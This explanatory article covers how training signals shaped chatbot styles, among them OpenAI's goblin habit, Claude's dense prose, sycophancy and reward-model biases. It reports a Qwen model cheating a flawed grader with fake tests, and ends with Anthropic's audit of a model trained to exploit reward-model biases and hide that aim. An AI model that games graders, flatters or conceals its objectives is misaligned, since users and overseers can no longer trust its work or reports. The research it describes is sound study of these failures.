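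A rewarded behaviour can also spread without recycled examples. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen on programming problems with a flawed grader, which the model could satisfy by writing a fake test. They trained it only under a prompt that cast it as a programmer, and it learned to cheat on 49.8% of problems. It cheated on 53.6% under a different prompt that explicitly forbade cheating. The Nerdy reward could therefore have spread the goblins directly, with the recycled data adding to the effect.

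The researchers also found a way to limit how much a habit trained under one prompt spreads to others. While training Qwen to mention goblins under the helpful-assistant prompt, they mixed in answers that the original model had written under its default prompt. The trained model mentioned goblins in 62.7% of its answers under the helpful-assistant prompt, but in only 4.0% under the other prompts. OpenAI has not said whether it uses a similar method when it trains personalities.

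### How good the evidence is

OpenAI showed that the Nerdy reward was a cause, and its account is the most complete published explanation of how a training signal changed a chatbot's style. The company identified the signal, measured how strongly it favored words like "goblin", and tracked those words through training.

OpenAI didn't report a training run without the Nerdy reward, so it hasn't shown by experiment that the reward caused the quirk. The closest test tracked the words with and without the Nerdy prompt, but the reward was in place both times. As with GPT-4o, retraining without the suspected signal would show whether it was the cause. Another run that kept the reward but left out the recycled answers would show how much the recycling added. Such runs are expensive for a harmless quirk, although a smaller model might have been enough.

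The fall in goblin mentions after mid-March provides very little evidence about the reward's role, because when OpenAI retired Nerdy, it also withdrew a prompt that encouraged playful language. If everybody who had used Nerdy switched to another personality and then saw goblins at the same rate as other users, total mentions would drop to 33.3 / 97.5, or about 34% of their previous level, without any change to the model. OpenAI attributed the fall to the retirement of the personality.

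GPT-5.5 provides better evidence about the prompt's role. Users couldn't select Nerdy with it, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, so the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt. But the two models differed in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the reward's effect either.

OpenAI also didn't say what produced the Nerdy scores. Mother Jones described them as rankings by human evaluators, but OpenAI's post doesn't mention people. The scores could equally have come from another model that judged how well an answer fitted the Nerdy prompt. In that case, the preference for goblins might have originated in that model.

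### Whether the fix worked

OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered out training data containing the creature words. The company said this made goblins less likely to appear too often or in unsuitable places, but it gave no figures for a model trained that way. Its post came out only days after GPT-5.5, which had started training too early to benefit from the changes.

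It is still unclear whether later models lost the habit. Wu and colleagues reviewed the evidence on verbal tics up to 1 October 2026, by which time OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. They found few comparable measurements for the newest models from any developer. They also describe a note OpenAI published in September about the writing of GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which used side-by-side examples to address stock terminology and awkward phrasing. Such examples can show that a model can write without a tic, but not how often the tic still appears.

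Even a model that never mentioned goblins would be only limited evidence for OpenAI's explanation, because OpenAI changed the reward and filtered the training data together. Filtering out a word should make a model use it less, whatever made it common. The absence of goblins would therefore show only that the two changes together were enough. Checking whether other playful words that the filter didn't cover had also become rarer would give better evidence about the reward.

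### What outsiders could have inferred

Before OpenAI's post, most outsiders knew only the line in the Codex prompt. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* guessed from it that OpenAI was correcting a habit of the model. The researcher Ethan Mollick made the same guess in a post that Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reprints. He reasoned that developers usually keep system prompts as short as possible, so the model would probably mention goblins a lot without the line. He was right about the model's behaviour, but his reasoning didn't explain the cause.

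The forum post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* collected some of the causes that others suggested. The writer Scott Alexander thought that a couple of human raters must have liked goblin imagery, and that a quirk of training had given their approval too much weight. Andy Ayrey suspected heavy training on programming problems, because good engineers talk about "cursed" behaviour in code and the model might have extended that way of thinking. Alexander's guess was closer, since training had given too much reward to a certain kind of imagery. But OpenAI has not confirmed that such raters existed, and he didn't connect the habit with a personality setting.

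The post's author also ran some tests, but the results were misleading. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times it was asked for a creature beginning with G, and it never mentioned a goblin in ten answers about fantasy and adventure. GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" more readily than GPT-5.5 in two of the word games, although OpenAI found the habit much stronger in the later models. The author took the results as evidence against an explanation based on human feedback, and slightly favoured one based on coding personas.

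These tests asked for a single word, so they couldn't measure ChatGPT's habit of using goblins as metaphors in chatty explanations. The samples were also too small. If a model mentions goblins in one answer in 1,000, a sample of ten answers has only a 1% chance of including a mention, and a 95% chance requires about 3,000 answers. One commenter who asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humour saw goblins in every other turn of one conversation.

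Arena had enough conversations to confirm that the habit was real, and it posted a chart of how often successive GPT models used words such as "goblin", "gremlin" and "troll". Its version of GPT-5.5 didn't have the instruction against mentioning creatures, so the chart showed how the model wrote without it. The results were good evidence that the goblins didn't depend on ChatGPT's prompts. But the chart sorted answers by model, so it couldn't show that the habit was concentrated in one of ChatGPT's personalities.

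To find that out, someone would have had to collect many ChatGPT answers and sort them by personality. The difference was 78-fold, so even a modest collection would have been enough to identify Nerdy as the source. Sorting alone couldn't have shown whether a reward had contributed along with the Nerdy prompt, which would have been the obvious explanation for the goblins.

Anyone with the text of the Nerdy prompt could have sent it, with the same questions, to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 through the API. A large increase in goblin mentions under the same prompt would have suggested a change in the model. The cause could have been the Nerdy reward, another reward or SFT examples full of goblins, and OpenAI could tell these apart only because it had the reward scores and the training data.

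## Claude's dense prose and the explanation that it learned to write for other models (August to October 2026)

In the summer of 2026, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become hard to understand and nicknamed the style "Claudish". A Claude Code user who blogs at slhck.info (2026) gave an example on 22 June: "Cap the study-lifecycle handlers so a hung study can't wedge the deep-link…" This probably means the program should limit how long it spends on each study, so that one frozen study can't block a link.

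The blogger described compressed half-sentences full of jargon, with nouns in place of adjectives, and noticed more of them after Claude had worked by itself for a while. Claude also misjudged what its readers already knew. When it corrected a report, it marked some findings as "Retracted", which confused anyone who hadn't seen the first version.

Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist, built a translator for the style, and it attracted over a million views on X. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, he explains that Claudish uses terms from technical fields, such as "gated on" and "load-bearing", to pack complicated relationships into very short statements. At least some of this vocabulary is older than the complaints. "Load-bearing" was in the title of the audit of Claude Code that Laurenzo's team produced with Claude's help in early April, two weeks before Anthropic released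 Opus 4.7.

Most critics thought the decline began with that release. *Claude Opus 5 Is Highly Capable, But Is No Mythos*, a review by thezvi that was online by 26 August, describes a trend that started with Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and continued in Opus 5, which an unusually large number of people disliked talking to. It quotes a user who approved of Opus 5 "except I have no idea what it is talking about half the time". But it also cites a short-story benchmark in which Opus 5 came first by a wide margin.

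### Guesses from June and August

The blogger at slhck.info assumed that reinforcement learning had focused on edits to code. A programmer reviewing an edit wants to see only what changed, but a report's reader needs the whole argument. The blogger based this guess on Claude's outputs and a general idea of how companies train such models.

In *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?*, published on 3 August, cmart (2026) considered two other causes. The first was that people had preferred such sentences in millions of comparisons. The blogger doubted this because writers have competed for readers for centuries without ending up with Claude's style. The second, which cmart called wildly speculative, was that some people at Anthropic wanted Claude's text to be easy to recognise, partly to expose competitors who trained their models on it.

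The guess closest to Anthropic's later explanation came from thezvi, who suggested that training for Opus 5 had focused on the role of a subagent, and that this had side effects on the model's personality and way of interacting. A subagent takes a limited task from another model and reports back to it. Because its usual reader is another model, such training could easily produce text that people find hard to follow, though thezvi didn't spell out that step. Thezvi also didn't infer this from outputs alone, but relied partly on the system card, Anthropic's published report on its tests of the model.

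Another August post, *why does claude seem to make abstract things into actors*, described Claude's habit of personifying abstract things and did not guess at the cause. Ordinary English does this too, as in "five dollars will buy you a ticket", but Claude did it much more. Anyone with enough text could check that observation, unlike the guesses about training, which only Anthropic could check.

### Kernion's explanation

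Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). The company said the new model was easier to understand, put key information earlier and followed writing instructions more closely, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

The next day Jackson Kernion, an Anthropic engineer who works on Claude's fine-tuning, explained why Opus 4.6 had been the last model to write well. The Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家) covered his explanation in *Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* ("Anthropic engineer explains why Claude's writing got worse", 2026).

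Kernion said that Anthropic had optimised the later models more for mathematics and code, and had also trained them heavily to write technical explanations for other AI models. He considered this second kind of training the main reason for Claudish. Language models can keep far more in working memory than people can and pick up subtler information, so the training led to a way of writing that suited models but was too dense for human readers.

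He traced the problem to reinforcement learning, which rewards some explanations for being clear to models and others for being clear to people. The more a developer trains on mathematics and code, the more it must reward concise, readable explanations to compensate.

The compensation has to grow. Suppose, for example, that one reward signal measures whether another model can solve a task after reading an explanation, and a second measures whether a person can follow the explanation.

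| Explanation | Score with a model as reader | Score with a person as reader |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.95 | 0.4 |
| Plain | 0.90 | 0.9 |

The plain explanation scores 0.05 lower with model readers and 0.5 higher with human readers, so it scores higher overall only if human readers have more than a tenth of the weight of model readers. If the developer doubles the weight on model readers, the minimum weight on human readers doubles too. A developer that added mathematics and coding tasks and changed nothing else could therefore push its models into dense prose without ever rewarding jargon.

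Kernion thought Anthropic had found a better balance in Opus 5.5 and said he hadn't been this happy with a model's writing since Opus 4.6. According to IT之家, he didn't claim that Opus 5.5 wrote better than Opus 4.6, and called the problem hard to solve.

### Measuring the style

*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, October 2026) measured the writing of 14 language models. Nine were at or near the frontier: four Claude models, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small versions of Llama and Olmo.

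They collected text in three settings:

- For casual chat, 12 of the models each held ten conversations with a simulated user, played by an older Claude model.
- For coding, the nine larger models each looked for bugs in five real software projects and discussed the fixes with a simulated owner.
- For essays, all 14 models wrote ten answers to each of seven school assignments.

Clark and colleagues reached the nine larger models through Amazon's API and, within each setting, gave them all the same instructions except for the names of the assistant and its developer. The prompts in Anthropic's own products therefore can't explain the results. Anthropic did add a length limit to Claude Code's prompt in April, but it lasted only four days.

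They then counted constructions that earlier research had linked to reading difficulty. To test whether a model could have expressed the same content more simply, they machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and back into English. If a construction became rarer after translation, a more ordinary wording was available. The table shows the results for most of the larger models.

| Construction | Example from a model | After the round trip |
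|---|---|---|
| Rare word pairs | "verified red" | Fewer in all three settings |
| Nouns used as verbs | "calendar it" | Generally fewer in all three settings |
| Things as subjects of verbs that normally need a person or animal | "the time objection misunderstands how service actually functions" | Generally fewer in all three settings |
| Relative clauses without "that" | "one of the best genres you could pick" | Generally fewer in all three settings |
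| Three or more nouns in a row | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | Fewer in chat and coding, little change in essays |
| Long distances between related words | "The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches you zero chords" | Shorter in chat and coding, but not in essays |

The first example comes from a sentence Opus 5 used four times in one coding conversation: "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original." Programmers call a failing test red, so Opus 5 meant that it had run each test on the old code and seen it fail. In the last example, a reader has to remember the guitar until the verb "teaches" nine words later.

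Round-trip translation is an imperfect control. Translation programs tend to replace unusual phrases with common ones, whoever wrote them, so a good novelist's sentences would probably lose some of the same features. Clark and colleagues didn't report testing it on human writing. Their comparison between models is more informative, because the same translation program changed the Llama models' text very little.

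They also compared the models with people, using film subtitles for chat, the question-and-answer site StackExchange for coding, and 2,934 highly rated school essays. All nine larger models used rare word pairs and gave inanimate subjects animate verbs more often than the human writers did. Most also had longer dependencies, more stacked nouns and more relative clauses without "that" in chat.

These human baselines are incomplete for the features that matter most for Claudish. Clark and colleagues compared rare word pairs and inanimate subjects with human writing only in the essays, so both findings about all nine models depend on a comparison with pupils in grades 6 to 12. An adult expert would also use rarer word pairs than a pupil. For chat, the baseline was film dialogue, which contains fewer stacked nouns than a conversation about mortgages. But the small chat versions of Llama and Olmo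 wrote the same essays and stayed much closer to the pupils on these measures, so adult vocabulary is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The study counts features that slowed readers down in other experiments, but no one measured how long people took to read Claude's answers or how much they understood.

### Differences between the models

The study's best evidence that training after the base stage affects style comes from the Olmo models. The base, chat and reasoning versions all have 7 billion parameters, and the shift towards rare word pairs grew from each version to the next. In the reasoning version it was as large as in the frontier models, so size alone can't explain the style. But the versions differ in the example answers they were trained on as well as in their reinforcement learning. The reasoning version also ran under a different system prompt, because its software discarded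 the one the researchers sent.

Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of features that make prose difficult, and in eight of them the 95% uncertainty intervals didn't overlap. If the comparisons were independent and each equally likely to favour either model, Opus 5.5 would score lower on 19 or more of them about once in 9,000 times. They aren't independent, because several measures come from the same conversations, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. The result supports Kernion's view that the writing had improved. Playtech's *Claude Opus 5.5 renunță aproape complet la unul dintre cele mai evidente* reports that Arena found other differences in style, including about 95% fewer em dashes.

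The study includes Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5, but not Opus 4.6, 4.7 or 4.8, so it doesn't show whether Claude's prose became denser after Opus 4.6, as users and Kernion believed.

GPT-5.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 use many of the same constructions as Claude. This fits the part of Kernion's explanation about mathematics and code, since other companies also train heavily on both, but it doesn't show whether they train their models to write for other models. Some may have picked up the style by imitation instead. In August, cmart noticed it in Kimi K3 and attributed it to training on Claude's answers.

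### Can a length penalty make prose denser?

Clark and colleagues proposed that a model no longer has to be understood to earn rewards for correct answers, and that limits on how much text it can process encourage it to use fewer tokens. They tested the second claim on a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

The model's task was to turn a structured description of an event into an English sentence. It could often choose between two correct versions, such as "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote". The reward was

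R = correctness × format − λ × number of tokens

where correctness and format were each 0 or 1. The researchers tried four values of the length penalty λ, from 0 to 0.1. They ran the training both with and without a second penalty, weighted by β, for drifting away from the original model. When both versions of a sentence are correct and one is Δ tokens shorter, the best possible policy satisfies

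log(short / long) = log(short / long in the original model) + λΔ/β

Suppose the original model uses each version half the time and the versions differ by one token. With β = 0.04, the value used in the experiment, the formula gives the short version a share of 56% at λ = 0.01, 68% at λ = 0.03 and 92% at λ = 0.1. Without a penalty for drift, only the length of training limits the change. In those runs, even the smallest length penalty made the model leave out "that" more than 98% of the time in the constructions used in training. People use both versions, and tend to include "that" when what follows is hard to predict.

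The length penalty is therefore a tested cause of this habit. The habit also spread to other sentences with an optional "that", but much less to unrelated constructions. Of four of these, only the choice between "the old house's roof" and "the roof of the old house" shifted, and only in the runs without a penalty for drift. In one of the other three, the original model already preferred the short form so strongly that it had little room to change.

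The researchers used group relative policy optimisation but didn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, because that division can make a length penalty much stronger. Suppose all 16 answers to a problem are correct, half have 12 tokens and half 13, and λ is 0.01. Their rewards are only 0.005 above or below the average, but the division turns these differences into +1 for the shorter answers and −1 for the longer ones. Once a model solves most of its training problems, length can become the main source of differences in reward between its answers.

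There is no public evidence that Anthropic used a length penalty on the models with the dense prose. The experiment also had no AI reader, so it didn't test the main cause Kernion proposed. The two explanations suggest different remedies. Kernion recommended rewarding explanations that are both concise and readable, while the experiment suggests that rewarding concision alone would make dense prose worse.

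### What supports the explanation

Kernion's explanation is a stated cause. He works on the training he described, and he admitted a fault in his employer's product, though he did so the day after Anthropic released a model that it said was easier to understand. His explanation is plausible, but Anthropic has published no reward scores, training data or comparison runs to support it. He also named several things that changed together, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the style came from writing for other models and how much from the mathematics and code.

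Clark and colleagues measured the style, but not Claude's training. They call their explanation based on rewards for correct answers speculation, and acknowledge that they couldn't study frontier models during post-training. Physics arXiv Blog (2026), in *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why*, took Opus 5.5 as proof that developers can train frontier models to be intelligible. Kernion's statement supports that conclusion, but the measurements alone don't, because Opus 5.5 differs from Opus 5 in many ways.

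The agreement between these accounts is also limited evidence. slhck.info and thezvi guessed before Kernion spoke, so their guesses count as predictions, though loose ones. One correctly pointed to training on code and the other to work for other models, but neither mentioned mathematics or a balance between rewards. Other people had guessed different causes, and with several guesses in circulation, one was fairly likely to come close.

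The paper came out a month after Kernion's explanation, so its hypothesis isn't a prediction of what he said, though it may still have been independent. Clark and colleagues don't cite him, and they had collected the chat and coding text from eight of the nine larger models by 10 September, almost two weeks before he spoke. But they could have settled on their explanation of the results after that.

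Outsiders could check part of the story by giving the same prompts to Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and counting the same constructions. A jump after Opus 4.6 would confirm the date of the change. To test the cause, Anthropic would have to train a model without the explanations written for other models and leave everything else the same. An easier check would be for Anthropic to write dense and plain versions of the same explanations and see which get higher scores from its reward signals.

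## Experiments in which the training signal was known in advance

In the cases so far, people started with a chatbot's style and looked for its cause. Researchers can also choose the training signal first and measure the style it produces. Meta has done this with real users of its chatbot, and several teams have done it with small open models. Anthropic has tested the opposite direction by giving a model a cause that it knew but hid from four teams, then asking them to find it.

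### Training on heart reactions

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to give it a heart, which they do for about 1 message in 1,000. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which messages would get a heart. Like OpenAI's thumbs-up reward, it relied on reactions from the people who wrote the prompts.

The team then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. The versions differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, with helpfulness weighted at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in all three. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

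| Measure | Weight on hearts: 0 | Weight on hearts: 0.1 | Weight on hearts: 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Answers that contain "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Change in length | – | +1% | −2% |

The team changed only the weight on the heart reward, so these differences can be attributed to it. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, which the researchers noticed when they read the answers and confirmed with a sentiment classifier. Answers hardly changed in length. The team had made sure that its reward model had little preference for long answers, so training on approval doesn't have to make a chatbot wordy.

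The farewells arose because people often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

The extra farewells probably did little to raise the number of hearts. They appeared in about 2% more answers, and if those answers were twice as likely as usual to get a heart, the farewells would account for about 2 points of the 28% increase. Most of the increase must have come from something else, such as the cheerful tone.

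The cause would have been hard to guess from the farewells alone. If a chatbot cuts conversations short and asks fewer questions, people might suspect that the company wants to save computing power, not that it is training the chatbot to be loved.

The team treated every prompt as independent, although the same user could send several, so its uncertainty intervals are probably a little too narrow. Even as reported, the interval for the lower-weight version is an increase of about 1% to 19%, and chance could explain much of that result. The interval for the higher-weight version is 19% to 37%.

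Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so it offered little protection against pleasant falsehoods. They didn't measure sycophancy, but in a 2026 paper in Nature, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher showed that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

### Rewards for agreement

In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants, and showed that both people and preference models often preferred a well-written sycophantic answer. Preference models, which include reward models, judge which of two answers is better. Many later papers concluded from these results that chatbots in general flatter because human raters reward flattery.

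Agreement isn't a fault when the user is right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, counted only inappropriate agreement, in which a model endorses a claim that it should have corrected or qualified. They wrote roughly 3,300 test messages, labelled the validity of each claim in advance, and used an AI grader to classify the answers. Its classifications matched the majority of three human raters on 92% of 299 examples.

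They used the same grader to check whether human raters in three public datasets had preferred agreeable answers. In the Arena votes, the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the rejected one did in 28.4% of pairs and less in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points. The gap was 10.6 points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, but only 1.5 in Community Alignment, for which annotators in five countries compared answers. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable one. Raters' preference for agreement therefore depends on who they are and what the developer asks them to do.

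The team then ran a training experiment with an AI judge in place of human raters. The team picked 20 values that sound desirable, such as empathy and supportiveness, and asked Claude Opus to write a grading rubric for each. The team didn't mention sycophancy in its instructions, but some of the rubrics rewarded it. In the rubric for social harmony, Claude Opus told the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

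For each value, the researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B with a rubric that emphasised it and another with a rubric that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 steps of group relative policy optimisation, the models trained to show the value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained to show its opposite. Training with a neutral judge resulted in a rate of 37.9%. The gap between the two groups grew steadily during training, from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at step 1,000.

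The difference was small but went in the same direction in all 20 pairs. If each direction were equally likely, this would happen by chance about once in a million times. But the team had searched for values that would make a judge favour sycophantic answers. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can cause sycophancy, but not how often this happens when companies train chatbots.

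Adding information about the user had a larger effect than these rewards and required no training. When the researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7.0 points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the effect came from the match between the profile and the question.

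The profiles described invented people, and the effect weakened when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. But the result supports OpenAI's remark that memory sometimes made GPT-4o more sycophantic. Turning on a memory feature could make a chatbot more agreeable without changing its weights.

### How much sycophancy comes before preference training

If human preferences were the main source of sycophancy, it should appear mostly in the stage of training that uses them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three families of open models whose developers had released a checkpoint from every stage. The table shows the results on ELEPHANT, a benchmark that measures how readily a model validates users and accepts their framing of a personal problem.

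| Model | Base model | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Nearly all the increase came before preference training. Yang and colleagues also used two other benchmarks, one for agreement with the user's opinions and one for giving up a correct answer under pressure. In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, the SFT model was already at least 92% as sycophantic as it was after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average.

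The benchmarks give conflicting results for the base models. On the benchmark that applies pressure, all three gave up correct answers more often than their SFT versions did. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), a 2023 study had found sycophancy in models before any post-training, but the result didn't replicate on OpenAI's base models.

The largest late increase in agreement with users' opinions came, unexpectedly, from a final round of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which score answers that a program can check. Olmo 3 agreed with users 81.8% of the time after preference training and 93.5% after this round. Someone examining only the preference data would have missed most of that increase.

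Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that separated sycophantic answers from others, then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. SFT and preference data had similar average scores in two of the three model families, and preference data scored somewhat higher in the third, Olmo 3. But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all SFT data.

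This doesn't rule out human preferences as a cause of the sycophancy. Much of the SFT data came from commercial chatbots that had gone through preference training, so a new model could have learned their raters' tastes by imitation. Mentions of goblins spread in a similar way at OpenAI, through model answers reused as training data. SFT also comes before preference training and may leave little for it to add, even if preference training would have raised sycophancy just as much in a base model.

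The findings are also compatible with OpenAI's account of April 2025, which covered only the increase in sycophancy from one version of GPT-4o to the next. A new reward could have caused that increase even if most of the earlier sycophancy came from SFT.

### What reward models overvalue

A reward model can introduce preferences that its human raters never had. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect for five features of an answer: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

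The researchers had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, such as jargon, and then rewrite the result to remove the exaggeration. Both versions in each pair were therefore rewrites, and ideally they differed only in that feature. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs, with three judges for each pair. The researchers compared the majority verdicts with the choices of four open reward models and of three commercial models acting as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

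On average, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed more than 50% of the time, which is worse than chance. Disagreement over lists was only about 13%. Reward models strongly favour lists, but people in this study did too.

The commercial judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. A company that replaced its human raters with such a judge could therefore make its chatbot more flattering, even if the judge's instructions never mentioned flattery. The reward models chose sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did, but they disagreed with people on 40.6% of the individual pairs, so they roughly matched people's overall rate without reliably predicting which answer people would choose.

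To see where these preferences came from, the researchers examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, the dataset used to train all four reward models. When only one answer in a pair used a list, the label favoured that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, so the reward models' strong preference for jargon goes well beyond the slight imbalance in the labels. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

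The team also added examples in which the rejected answer had an exaggerated feature, and trained the reward models further. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose by about 4 points for sycophancy and 5 for lists, which the original models had not over-rewarded.

This shows that data can correct a reward model's preference, but it's weaker evidence that the original data caused the preference, since extra examples could suppress it whatever its source.

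In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five newer reward models, including the leader of a public ranking. An older model rewarded long answers to mathematics problems, but several of the newer ones penalised them, apparently because their developers had overcorrected. All five penalised uncertainty, and their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure".

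Fein and colleagues also tested sycophancy on questions that each reward model could answer by itself. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models preferred it between 24% and 63% of the time. The team removed much of the bias about length and uncertainty by subtracting a single direction from the model's activations. That didn't work for sycophancy, because the same direction also carried useful agreement with users who were right.

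### Preferences that come from other models

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model and keep what that model has learned. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied the value biases that carry over. They gave ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score of every word in the vocabulary as an answer.

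Reward models built on Google's Gemma gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". Those built on Meta's Llama gave higher scores to words about achievement and independence, such as "success" and "freedom". The underlying language models showed the same difference before reward-model training.

To rule out differences in the preference data as the cause, the team trained its own reward models from Gemma and Llama with identical data and settings. The gap between the two narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Closing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more for this pair of models. A gap between Gemma and a third family, Alibaba's Qwen, remained even after 100,000 comparisons.

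These results concern single words, so they don't show that a Gemma-based reward model produces a warmer chatbot. But they suggest that two companies could use the same votes from the same raters and still reward different tones.

A reward model can also favour answers that sound like a particular chatbot. Fein and colleagues calculated how likely each of ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families was to write each of 4,800 answers. An answer counted as one model's style if that model assigned it an unusually high probability compared with the other nine. The researchers then correlated this measure with the scores from the five reward models.

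The average correlation was about 0.1 in absolute value. Each reward model had stronger correlations with some individual styles, between 0.2 and 0.4 in either direction, which corresponds to 4% to 16% of the variation in how it ranked answers. Some of this may reflect quality, because a better model's typical answers deserve higher scores, and the researchers couldn't fully separate style from quality.

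### Why one style can have several origins

These results suggest several possible sources of a cheerful tone that a developer could check. Users may have reacted with hearts to cheerful answers, or an AI judge may have used a rubric that rewarded empathy. Even if the raters were neutral, the reward model may have inherited a bias toward warm words from its base model. The tone may also have come from SFT examples written by another chatbot, or from a user profile in the prompt.

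Comparing the model before and after the change doesn't solve the problem, for a reason that follows from the mathematics of reinforcement learning. When training maximises a reward r with a penalty of strength τ for drifting away from the original model, the best possible new model satisfies

new probability of an answer = original probability × exp(r / τ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Christian and colleagues point out that the formula also works backwards. For almost any two models, one can calculate a reward that would turn the first into the second:

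r = τ × log(new probability / original probability) + a constant for each prompt

In Meta's experiment, for example, the team rewarded predicted hearts, which happened to correlate with goodbyes. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, which multiplies the odds by about 4. Since log 4 ≈ 1.4, the formula gives an equivalent bonus of 1.4τ for saying goodbye, although the team never rewarded goodbyes directly.

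The calculation would give the same bonus if the farewells had come from SFT examples or even a new system prompt. It expresses the change in outputs as a reward, and some reward will always fit. Showing that the developer used a reward requires other evidence.

### A model trained to please its reward model

In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* a test of whether investigators could find the training signal behind a chatbot's behavior. Their team at Anthropic invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as rating recipes higher if they contained chocolate, even where it didn't belong, and rating answers lower if they told people to see a doctor.

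The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about the biases, including research abstracts and a food blog that mentioned an Oxford study. They then used SFT and reinforcement learning to make the model exploit 47 of the biases. In this stage, the training examples never demonstrated the other five, and the reward did not depend on them.

The trained model also exploited the five unrewarded biases. When the researchers left out the invented documents, it exploited them much less. It had apparently learned a general tendency to write whatever it was told reward models scored highly. As a further check, the researchers showed it a news article about a newly discovered bias, and it sometimes exploited that bias when answering an unrelated question.

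One of the five held-out habits was ending a poem with a stanza about the poem itself. Training did not reward these stanzas, though a reader who noticed them might reasonably conclude that it had. They resulted from training on the documents combined with rewards for quite different habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes.

Finally, the researchers trained the model to keep its aim secret, partly by making concealment one of the rewarded biases and partly by training the model against questions designed to expose the aim.

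### How three teams found the cause

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. To succeed, a team had to trace the odd stanzas to the model's beliefs about reward models and identify more than 90% of the biases.

| Team | Access | Hours of work in total | Found the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 31 | Yes |
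| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | API only | More than 70 | No |

The data included 4.5 million sequences from the model's early training, and about 1 in 10,000 was an invented document that explicitly explained the biases. All three successful teams found these documents and could then easily list the remaining biases.

Team 1 used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. One researcher entered a sentence about an AI model with worrying behaviour and checked which features it activated. One feature was about biases in reward models, and the text that activated it led the researcher to the documents. The search took 90 minutes.

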